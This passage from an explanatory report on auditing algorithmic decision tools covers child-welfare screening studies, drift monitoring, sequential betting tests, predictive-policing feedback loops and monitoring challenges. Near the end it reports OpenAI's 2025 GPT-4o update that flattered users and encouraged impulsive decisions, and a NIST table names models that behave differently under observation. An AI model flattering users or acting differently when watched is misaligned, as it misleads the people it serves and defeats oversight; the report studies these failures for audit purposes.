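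The usual objection to wider audits is that they are less precise and harder to repeat. Two auditors with the same test cases should calculate the same false positive rate, but they may disagree about whether community oversight was adequate. Recruiting many real users also takes significant time and resources, according to *Why am I seeing this* (2024), which notes that auditors traditionally excluded them to maintain control.

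The review by Davis and colleagues gives this reply some support. The 58 documents assess 33 different qualities, and fewer than 5 per cent refer to an established standard or certification. Most of the work is also untried, since 65.5 per cent of the documents propose or outline an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Even these audits often measure only the model, for which far more measures exist.

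Narrow audits can be hard to repeat. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the weaknesses of current algorithm audits in general. Precise studies of Epic's sepsis model at one hospital produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.87, depending on which predictions they counted. Choosing the right predictions to count required knowing when doctors treat sepsis, which only a study of the setting could show.

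A wide audit can also keep its measurements separate from its judgements. An auditor can count the false alerts, report who approved the system and what alternatives they considered, and state which values support the conclusion about its purpose. Others can then repeat the count even if they reject the conclusion. Whether an audit does this depends on who controls it. Nearly three quarters of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed used an internal approach, and a company is unlikely to ask its own auditors whether it should have built the product. Radiya-Dixit's audit is meant only for people independent of the police.

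## Do a model's disparities carry over into the decisions people make with it?

A model audit measures how unequally a tool scores or selects people, but in many public agencies a staff member sees the score and then makes the decision. Staff may follow the score, ignore it, or overrule it more often for one group than for another. Child welfare screening is a good test case because researchers have studied the same kind of tool both alone and in use.

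### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, county staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the tool can affect only the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. They make up 85 per cent of the reports that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. About half of them involve a Black child, in a county where 13.5 per cent of residents are Black.

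The tool predicts whether a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records about everyone in the household, including earlier reports and contact with the courts, the jail and other county services, but it does not use race. The prediction becomes a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score among the children in the report. The first version, which the county used until November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate.

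Both labels are proxies for harm to a child, and the inputs are also disputed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the concern that appearing in public programme records is mainly a sign of poverty, and that the tool therefore directs more scrutiny at poor families. The tool's creators respond that using these records may be justified because they make the predictions more accurate.

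A caseworker reads the report and the family's records, makes a recommendation and then runs the tool. A supervisor sees the result and decides. Investigators never see the score. In the tool's first version, a predicted removal risk of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could overrule it if they documented their reasons. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff screened in only 66 per cent of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory.

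### The tool alone, and workers using it

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with a simulated policy in which the tool decides alone. That policy screens in every child who scores 15 or higher, the range the tool labels high risk.

After the study was finished, the county told the researchers that the numbers identifying individual children contained errors, and sent better data. The number of records after the tool's introduction fell from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated every calculation:

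| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (simulated), 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

A model audit of the tool would have reported a gap two and a half times as large as the one in the actual decisions. The correction weakened one part of the comparison. The researchers had chosen the threshold of 15 partly because it produced about as many investigations as the workers did, but in the corrected data the tool alone would have screened in about 59 per cent of these children, compared with about 47 per cent for the workers. A stricter rule doesn't remove the difference, though. If the county had investigated only the children marked as mandatory, it would have screened in 32.5 per cent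 of Black children and 20.8 per cent of White children, a gap of 11.7 points.

Other results changed when the data were corrected. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers in the original data (51.0 against 46.5 per cent) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4 against 50.4 per cent), and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Accuracy here means agreement with later removals and repeat reports, and an investigation can affect whether these happen.

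Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never designed the tool to work without people. They are right that the simulation does not show how introducing the tool affected Black and White families in the county. It estimates how large a disparity the scores would produce if staff always followed them, which is what a model audit measures. Cheng and colleagues add that critics fear a future agency might automate the decision to save money.

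### How staff overrule the score

In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors, who said they weighed the score against everything else in a report. Many considered the tool unreliable in predictable ways because it ignored the allegation itself and, according to six caseworkers and three supervisors, scored families too high if they had a long history with public services. One child scored 20, the maximum, but was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. In another case the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and neglected teeth.

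Five caseworkers said they also took into account racial bias in the reports and records they received. Others said they paid no attention to race. These accounts make the smaller gap plausible, but they are weak evidence of its cause. The interviews took place about three years after the decisions, when staff were using a newer version of the tool, and the researchers had shown them the disparity figures.

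A little algebra shows how a gap can shrink without any deliberate correction. Let $m_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the tool flags, $a_g$ the share of flagged children whom staff screen in, and $b_g$ the share of unflagged children whom staff screen in. The group's final screen-in rate is:

$$d_g = m_g a_g + (1-m_g)\,b_g$$

If staff treat both groups alike once they know the flag, $a$ and $b$ are the same for each group, and the gap in decisions is:

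$$d_A - d_B = (a-b)(m_A-m_B)$$

The model's gap therefore carries over in proportion to $a-b$, the difference that a flag makes to the chance of an investigation. If staff investigate every flagged child and no others, $a-b$ is 1 and the whole gap carries over. If they investigate flagged and unflagged children at the same rate, $a-b$ is 0 and none of the gap carries over.

In the original Allegheny data, the racial gap in workers' decisions was smaller than the gap in the tool's flags, mainly because workers often disagreed with the tool about children of both races. The counts imply that workers screened in 69 per cent of flagged Black children and 65 per cent of flagged White children, compared with 45 and 40 per cent of unflagged children. Flagged children were thus only about 25 percentage points more likely to be screened in, which would have reduced the tool's 20-point gap to about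 5 points. The actual gap was 9 points because workers screened in Black children somewhat more often than White children, whether or not the tool had flagged them. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise find that staff were more likely to screen in reports involving Black children at every level of risk.

Staff may agree with a flag because they read many of the same records as the tool, not because the flag persuaded them. A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues separate these explanations. For more than a year after the launch, the tool sometimes received wrong inputs and displayed the wrong score. The researchers compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later. Among cases displayed as 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. When a case should have been a mandatory screen-in, workers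 were about equally likely to screen it in whatever score they saw.

Staff had evidently noticed risks that the faulty scores missed. However, some recalculated scores differed because records had changed after the call, so they may reflect facts that nobody knew at the time. The tool still influenced decisions. The screen-in rate for cases that met the mandatory standard rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after it, while the overall rate stayed around 45 per cent.

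### Before and after the tool arrived

To tell whether the tool made the county's decisions more or less equal, researchers have to compare them with what staff would have decided without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues analyzed 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving White children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same risk score and similar characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points.

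The gap fell most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from 9.2. Investigation is the default for most of these reports, and staff need a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Workers had been treating Black and White families with the same high score differently, and the default left them less room to do so. This explains how the tool could reduce the gap in workers' decisions even though its own gap was larger.

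Attributing the change to the tool assumes that the gap would otherwise have followed its earlier course. For removals from home, the researchers could relax this assumption by using a comparison group. The county investigates all reports of abuse regardless of the score, so a racial trend unrelated to the tool should appear in those reports too. Relative to those reports, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48 per cent of its earlier size, though this is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

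The screening decision has no such comparison group, because staff screen in all the abuse reports. It is also unclear whether the tool was the only thing that changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change in procedure connected with the launch, but Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes the smaller racial differences to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes". In the yearly figures, the overall screening gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly widened again, while the reduction among the highest scores lasted.

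Two of the three authors also have a stake in the result. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county contracted them to build the tool and that they still work with the county on other projects. They also have interests in Social Data Analytics Ltd, a consulting company. The disclosure lists no such ties for Rittenhouse.

Other analyses of the same county found less change. Stapleton and colleagues found that the gap fell by only 0.7 points in their corrected data, but they counted children instead of reports, covered a much shorter period and did not adjust for differences between families. De-Arteaga and colleagues, also using a short period, found that the tool neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned, found a smaller gap in screening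 but, as Cheng and colleagues summarise it, possibly a larger one in accuracy. The evidence that the tool narrowed the screening gap is therefore moderate. None of these studies found that the screening gap widened, although someone might have predicted that from the tool's scores alone.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Random assignment can supply the comparison that Allegheny County lacks. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children so that the teams deciding on investigations could see a score for only about half the children. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups show the effect of giving teams access to the score.

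Vaithianathan and colleagues built this tool too, and their research centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. Grimon and Mills describe the trial as part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills registered the trial's design in advance.

The teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it, but they investigated children with high and low scores at about the same rate, with or without the tool. This means $a-b$ in the formula was close to zero, so almost none of the model's own disparities could carry over into the decisions.

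The score nevertheless affected which children the teams chose. When the teams could see it, the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment. Across all children, hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21 per cent, though that estimate on its own is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The teams also mentioned family structure and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave the teams a quick summary of the family's history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation, which the tool did not take into account.

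Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated without the tool, while the rates were similar with it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group compared had 23. The tool also appeared to narrow gaps in children's health between groups, but those changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported that they were jointly highly significant because of a software error.

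Grimon and Mills also simulated a policy like the one in Allegheny County, in which the tool alone picks the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. The gaps in investigation by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all wider than when teams used the tool, although some of the estimates are imprecise. For Hispanic and low-income children, the gaps were also significantly wider than when teams worked without it. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern at a different agency. But the simulation is weaker evidence than the part of the study that used random assignment.

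### Where staff barely react, or make the gap worse

Another Colorado county, Douglas, ran its own randomised trial of a similar tool and recorded some of the meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), who had no part in developing the tool, studied transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying it gave too much weight to old events. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, which helps explain the modest effects in the wider trial. According to Grimon and Mills, that trial also lacked the statistical power to detect effects on what later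 happened to the children, because of pandemic disruption and because families were randomised again each time someone reported them.

Allegheny County's experience with child welfare did not carry over even to its own housing programme, where another tool helps allocate services. Before that tool was introduced, White clients received services at higher rates than Black clients, even with the same score. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) found that these disparities largely persisted afterwards, at least partly because data quality and eligibility rules differed between the groups.

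People can also add to a disparity when they override a model's recommendations. Both Cheng et al. and De-Arteaga et al. discuss Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation but could override the recommendation. Their decisions became more racially unequal than before, and more unequal than the recommendations, so an audit of the recommendations alone would have understated the final gap. Judges in counties with a larger White population followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones.

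Disparities can occur during a hiring process even when the overall results are similar. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women were 51.5 per cent of the people registered and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not significant. Yet the ratio comparing women's and men's shortlisting rates was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries, both below four fifths. These gaps arose from a combination of the vacancies, staff's choice of keywords, software filters, manual shortlisting and employers' decisions.

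### How far a model audit predicts the final gap

On this evidence, a model audit poorly predicts the disparity in final decisions unless the auditor also knows how staff respond to the score. The same 18-point gap in flags could lead to a gap in decisions of 18 points, 7 points or none, or to a larger one if staff overrule the tool more readily for one group. The audit is still useful as a warning of what would happen if staff stopped exercising judgement. But it can't establish whether the tool has made decisions more or less equal, because that also depends on how unequal they were without it.

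The child welfare results come from favourable conditions, in which staff had information that the tool lacked, time to discuss cases, and permission to disagree. Recruiters using the CV tool from the earlier example have none of these advantages if they never open an application that scores below 70. Then $b$ is zero, and if they also advance nearly everyone above the threshold, almost all of the model's gap carries over into their decisions. Much the same would happen in a benefits office where a busy clerk approves each flag with a click.

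An agency can also move from one condition to the other without changing its model. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would catch its errors as well as they did. If newer staff rely on the score more, the tool's disparities will gradually carry over into their decisions, and an audit from the first two years would no longer describe the agency's decisions accurately.

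## How does a continuous audit track outcomes over time?

A change of staff is only one reason an audit's findings go out of date. To notice such changes in time, a continuous audit needs six parts, which for the CV tool could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Logged inputs and decisions | Each CV, its score, the model version, the threshold that day and what the recruiter did |
| Later outcomes | Performance ratings of the people hired, after a year |
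| A metric | The ratio of women's to men's interview rates |
| A reference period | The three months after the last full audit |
| An alarm rule | A warning below 0.85 and a halt below 0.80 |
| Someone obliged to act | A manager who must respond to an alarm within ten working days |

If the tool already favoured men during the reference period, a comparison with that period will show no change as long as it keeps favouring them. The auditor therefore also needs a fixed limit.

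An alarm also helps only if someone is required to respond to it. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which covers software for hospital pathology departments, recommends separate thresholds for investigating a problem and for suspending the software. It also recommends that someone approve each update and that the department have a plan for returning to the previous version. Retraining should not be automatic, because the cause may be something other than the model, such as a badly adjusted scanner that a technician needs to fix.

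An operator who does all this alone is monitoring the tool, not auditing it. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* takes this distinction from the internal audit profession, in which managers monitor their own processes and a separate audit function assesses risks and controls. The operator and the auditor usually work from the same logs, since only the operator can record every decision. To stay independent, the auditor fixes the metric and its limits before seeing the data, checks that the logs are complete, and reports alarms to someone outside the team that runs the tool. The auditor can check completeness by submitting, for example, 50 trial applications and seeing whether all 50 appear in the log.

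### What can change

Drift in the cases is a change in the inputs that reach the model. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new instruments that shift laboratory values. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) report in *Emerging algorithmic bias* that drift of this kind early in the Covid-19 pandemic increased one sepsis model's alerts by 43 per cent and led to its temporary shutdown.

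The inputs can also stay the same while their relation to outcomes changes, which researchers call concept drift. If a new treatment helps patients recover, a model trained on earlier records will overestimate the risk to patients with the same test results. For the CV tool, experience with a particular accounting program might stop predicting good work once the employer replaces that program.

The supplier may also change the model, sometimes without telling the customer, or users may come to rely more on the scores.

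Suppose the employer's new hires start to receive worse performance ratings. To find the cause, the auditor first runs a fixed set of old CVs through the tool. If their scores differ from last year's, someone has changed the model or the software that feeds it. If the scores match, the auditor compares recent CVs with those from the reference period, then checks whether a given score still predicts the same job performance. Finally, the auditor checks the logs to see whether recruiters now overrule the tool more or less often. More than one check may find a change, because a new kind of vacancy can attract different applicants and change what makes someone good at the job.

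### How clinical models drifted

Models often get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that followed 128 combinations of models and datasets in several fields and found that performance declined in 91 per cent of them. That figure is not an estimate of how many products in use will decline.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examined four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of observation.

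The study tracked the AUROC, which reflects how well a model ranks patients, and the calibration slope, which measures whether differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. Each cell gives the value before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards:

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
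|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUROC hardly changed in the first six months, while the slope fell by more than a tenth. An auditor who tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. In the meantime, the models would still have ranked patients fairly well but misstated their risk, so the wrong number of patients could have crossed the alert threshold.

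The decline correlated more closely with missing and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics. In systems A and B, recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes were among the fields that increasingly went missing. This is useful to an auditor, who can count blank fields on the day of a prediction, while the true outcome took one to three days to arrive for system A and two to eight weeks for system C.

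The evidence comes from one organisation and four anonymous systems, and it does not establish that missing data caused the decline. Staff may have caused part of the decline by responding well to the scores. If nurses act on a high score and keep a patient out of intensive care, a good prediction looks like a false alarm in the record. Systems A and B, which were designed to prompt quick action, also had the largest falls in calibration.

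Davis, Dorn and colleagues asked whether drift affects some groups more than others. They trained three models on operations that US veterans had in 2013, to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients.

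The researchers also ran a second version of each model, which a program adjusted whenever overall calibration got worse. These updates sometimes narrowed a gap between groups and sometimes widened it. In the pneumonia model without updates, calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, so the gap between them shrank. The updates restored calibration mainly for men, which widened the gap again. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the version without updates. It is therefore safer to track each group's own figures as well as the gap.

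The updates probably favoured men because the data included about ten times as many operations on men as on women, so overall calibration mostly reflected calibration for men. The study covers more than 1.7 million operations, but the researchers built the models for research, so the results do not show how surgeons would have reacted to the predictions.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Testing a tool every month produces false alarms in the same way as comparing many groups at once. Suppose the tool treats men and women equally, and each month the auditor tests that month's decisions at the 5 per cent level. Each test then has a 95 per cent chance of correctly raising no alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is:

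$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

An employer who receives an alarm could fairly reply that even a perfectly equal tool had nearly an even chance of causing one.

A stricter threshold helps here too. Dividing the 5 per cent among the twelve tests gives each a level of about 0.4 per cent, but the auditor has to decide in advance how many tests to run, and each test needs stronger evidence. A schedule with no fixed end could halve the level with each test, but the twelfth test would then use a level of about 0.001 per cent and would detect only very large gaps.

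### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapted a method that lets an auditor look at the data after every decision. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the tool favours one group. The auditor takes one decision about a man and one about a woman, writes 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and multiplies the stake as follows:

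$$K_t = K_{t-1} \times \bigl(1 + \lambda (a_t - b_t)\bigr)$$

Here $K_t$ is the stake after pair $t$, $a_t$ is the result for the man, $b_t$ is the result for the woman, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the stake grows by a fifth when only the man passes, shrinks by a fifth when only the woman does, and doesn't change when both get the same result. The auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

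If men and women pass at the same rate, gains and losses balance and the expected stake remains 1, however long the bet runs. If many auditors each tested such a tool and stopped when their stake reached 20, their average stake would therefore still be 1. No stake can fall below zero, so if more than one in twenty auditors reached 20, the average would exceed 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent. This result, Ville's inequality, holds no matter when the auditor decides to stop. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) describes the same guarantee as error control "at stopping times".

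Suppose instead that the tool passes 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Only the man passes in 35 per cent of pairs (0.5 × 0.7), and only the woman in 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.3). Because the stake multiplies, its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms. The average growth per pair is:

$$0.35 \ln 1.2 + 0.15 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.0303$$

The logarithm of the stake has to grow by $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, which at this rate takes about 99 pairs, though individual runs will vary by chance. The wait also depends on the smaller group's share of applicants. If women are a fifth of applicants, collecting 99 pairs takes about 500 applications.

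The wait also depends on the size of the bet, $\lambda$. At these rates, the best choice is $\lambda = 0.4$, which cuts the wait to about 73 pairs. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the losses are so heavy that the stake tends to shrink even though the tool is unequal. An auditor does not know the rates beforehand, so Chugg and colleagues recalculate $\lambda$ after each pair from the results so far. They also let it become negative, which reverses the bet if women turn out to have the advantage. The auditor may use any past result to set $\lambda$ but must fix it before seeing the next pair, or the guarantee fails.

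Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. If the pass rates are 50 and 40 per cent, even the best fixed bet needs about 298 pairs, roughly four times as many as it needs for a gap twice as large.

Drift causes another delay. Suppose the tool passes half of each group for the first 200 pairs, then starts passing 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. By then, a fixed bet of 0.2 will typically have shrunk the stake to about 0.13, and the alarm will take about 166 further pairs instead of 99. Recalculating the bet reduces this delay, because the bets tend to stay small until a gap appears. Chugg and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects a gap that opens and stays open. If a gap closes again after a few weeks, the test may never raise the alarm.

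Given enough data, this test, like any other, will also detect gaps too small to matter. The auditor can avoid this by setting a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and betting only on a gap larger than that. This takes two bets, one for each direction. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, the auditor raises an alarm only when one of the bets has multiplied its stake by 40, instead of 20.

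Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with a standard test on credit, census and health insurance data. When they repeated the standard test without correction, it occasionally found unfair models sooner, but it also raised false alarms very often. With a correction, it was usually slower than the betting test. These results support using betting tests for audits that have no fixed end, although the comparison did not include other methods designed for continuous use.

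One such method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which researchers have used to monitor clinical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. The chart adds up how far each reading exceeds its expected value, less a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative, so a long run of good readings does not delay the next alarm. A chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm, so users choose an alarm limit that makes these acceptably rare. The chart suits a hospital that wants an early prompt to check its equipment. A betting test is better when an alarm could lead to a penalty and the operator is likely to dispute it.

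Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing in general as a problem of this kind. The auditor would express each requirement as a constraint, such as a maximum gap in interview rates, and continually estimate the risk that the system is breaking it. When the risk passed a set level, somebody would have to intervene. This would let the auditor report how uncertain a finding is, instead of only a pass or fail. The approach works best for requirements that are already numerical, such as the four-fifths rule. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that safety has no comparably precise definition. They also warn that one average across all uses can mislead, since teachers planning lessons with a language model ask for very different things than programmers writing code with it.

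### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The betting test can compare selection rates on the day of each decision. Comparing error rates requires data on which applicants were suitable, and the employer gets that only after a year and only for the people it hired. If 1,000 people apply each month, the tool will have sorted 12,000 applicants before the first outcome is known.

Early signals such as blank fields can fill part of the gap, but they can't show how many good applicants the tool rejected. Someone again has to check a random sample of the unlabelled cases to estimate that number. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests such checks for software that clears healthy-looking chest X-rays without a radiologist. Once radiologists stop reading those images, the hospital has no radiologist reports to compare with the software's, so it would have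 radiologists read a random selection.

The sample has to be large if errors are rare. Suppose the software misses a disease in one of every 200 X-rays it clears. If radiologists reread 300 of them, there is a 22 per cent chance that they find no mistakes. An auditor who reports "no errors found" should therefore also report how many images the radiologists reread.

A continuous audit can sample some groups more heavily than others. A hospital might reread one in ten X-rays from older patients and one in a hundred from younger ones. Chugg and colleagues extend their test to such data by weighting each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a younger patient's X-ray would count ten times as much as an older patient's. The auditor needs to know those chances, and the test cannot account for a group that the hospital never samples.

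### When decisions shape the data

As in the earlier example of the safety agency, a model trained on inspections can preserve an old imbalance between two equally risky districts. If the districts differ even slightly in risk, the imbalance can grow.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends patrols to the areas with the most recorded crime. In its simplest model, one officer goes to one of two areas each day. The chance of choosing an area equals its share of all recorded crimes, and any crime the officer discovers there is added to the record. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to area A and 11 per cent of visits to area B. The paper proves that, in the long run, B will get all the patrols, although a fair allocation would send it only slightly more than half.

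In a simplified version of this process, police divide each round of patrols between A and B in proportion to the previous round's discoveries. If they split the first round equally, they make 11 discoveries in B for every 10 in A, so in the second round they send 11 patrols to B for every 10 to A. Those patrols again find crime more often in B, so the ratio rises to 12.1 to 10 and keeps growing by a factor of 1.1 each round. After 25 rounds, B receives about 92 per cent of the patrols, although its crime rate has never been more than a tenth higher than A's.

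Ensign and colleagues simulated the effect with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Dividing patrols between the two areas with the most recorded incidents in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to the first. The model eventually sent all of them there. When the researchers added crimes that residents reported, giving these equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear.

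As patrols concentrate in B, police record more crime there, and an audit that compared the predictions with those records would show the software becoming more accurate.

The remedy is to discard a larger share of the crimes that police discover in the places they visit most. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, the program discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other area. This has the same effect as dividing the safety agency's violations by its visits. With this correction, the simulated patrols approached the correct split. The method assumes that officers are equally good at noticing crime in both areas and that residents report it at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues concede that it might fail if these assumptions don't hold, and real crime reports often don't meet them.

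### What the logs and the research leave out

Every check described so far relies on records that someone decided to keep. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* examined 340 instructions that write to a log, sampled from 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for fairness, privacy or similar principles. Of these instructions, 73.2 per cent recorded no metric, only general information such as debugging messages. Another 14.1 per cent recorded training settings, and 5.0 per cent recorded measures of performance such as accuracy. The projects calculated fairness metrics but did not log them. One credit-risk project, for example, saved them in a separate file.

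The researchers recommend logging such metrics continuously, which would help, but the underlying records are more useful to an auditor. With each case's inputs, decision and group, the auditor can calculate any metric, including those the developer did not choose. Open-source projects are weak evidence of what a bank or hospital records in daily use. Only 22 practitioners answered the researchers' survey, a response rate of 0.8 per cent.

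The US standards agency NIST collected a broader range of views for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring:

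| Category | Question | One of the main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift without reliable true answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Little research on how people and AI influence each other |
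| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Models that behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Complex rules that keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

Some difficulties affect all six. Experts described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, poor sharing of information between companies, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Detailed logs can also expose users' private information. The workshops paid more attention to human factors than the papers did, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it does not test which methods work.

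It also covers monitoring in general, whoever does it. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when there were so many failures. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions. The distinction matters more for deciding what to measure than for collecting data, as an episode from the month the workshops began shows.

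### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. The standard tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers'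 concerns and released the update.

The company then monitored early use for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release therefore caught the problem within days, but only after the update had reached ChatGPT's users.

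The A/B test had a weakness similar to the one in predictive policing. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's A/B tests also use those ratings to judge a new version. A model that had learned to flatter users could therefore do well on the test because of its flattery. An independent measure, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong, would not have had this weakness.

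OpenAI's public Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. An outside auditor who asked for the test behind each requirement in the Model Spec could have found the gap in testing before release, without access to the model. This is easier to see in hindsight, but comparing a company's promises with its tests is ordinary audit work.

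OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also acknowledged that its tests would miss some problems that appear only in real use. OpenAI itself still chose the measures, decided when the evidence justified a withdrawal and wrote the account of what had gone wrong.

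## What did each kind of check show in Amsterdam's welfare fraud model?

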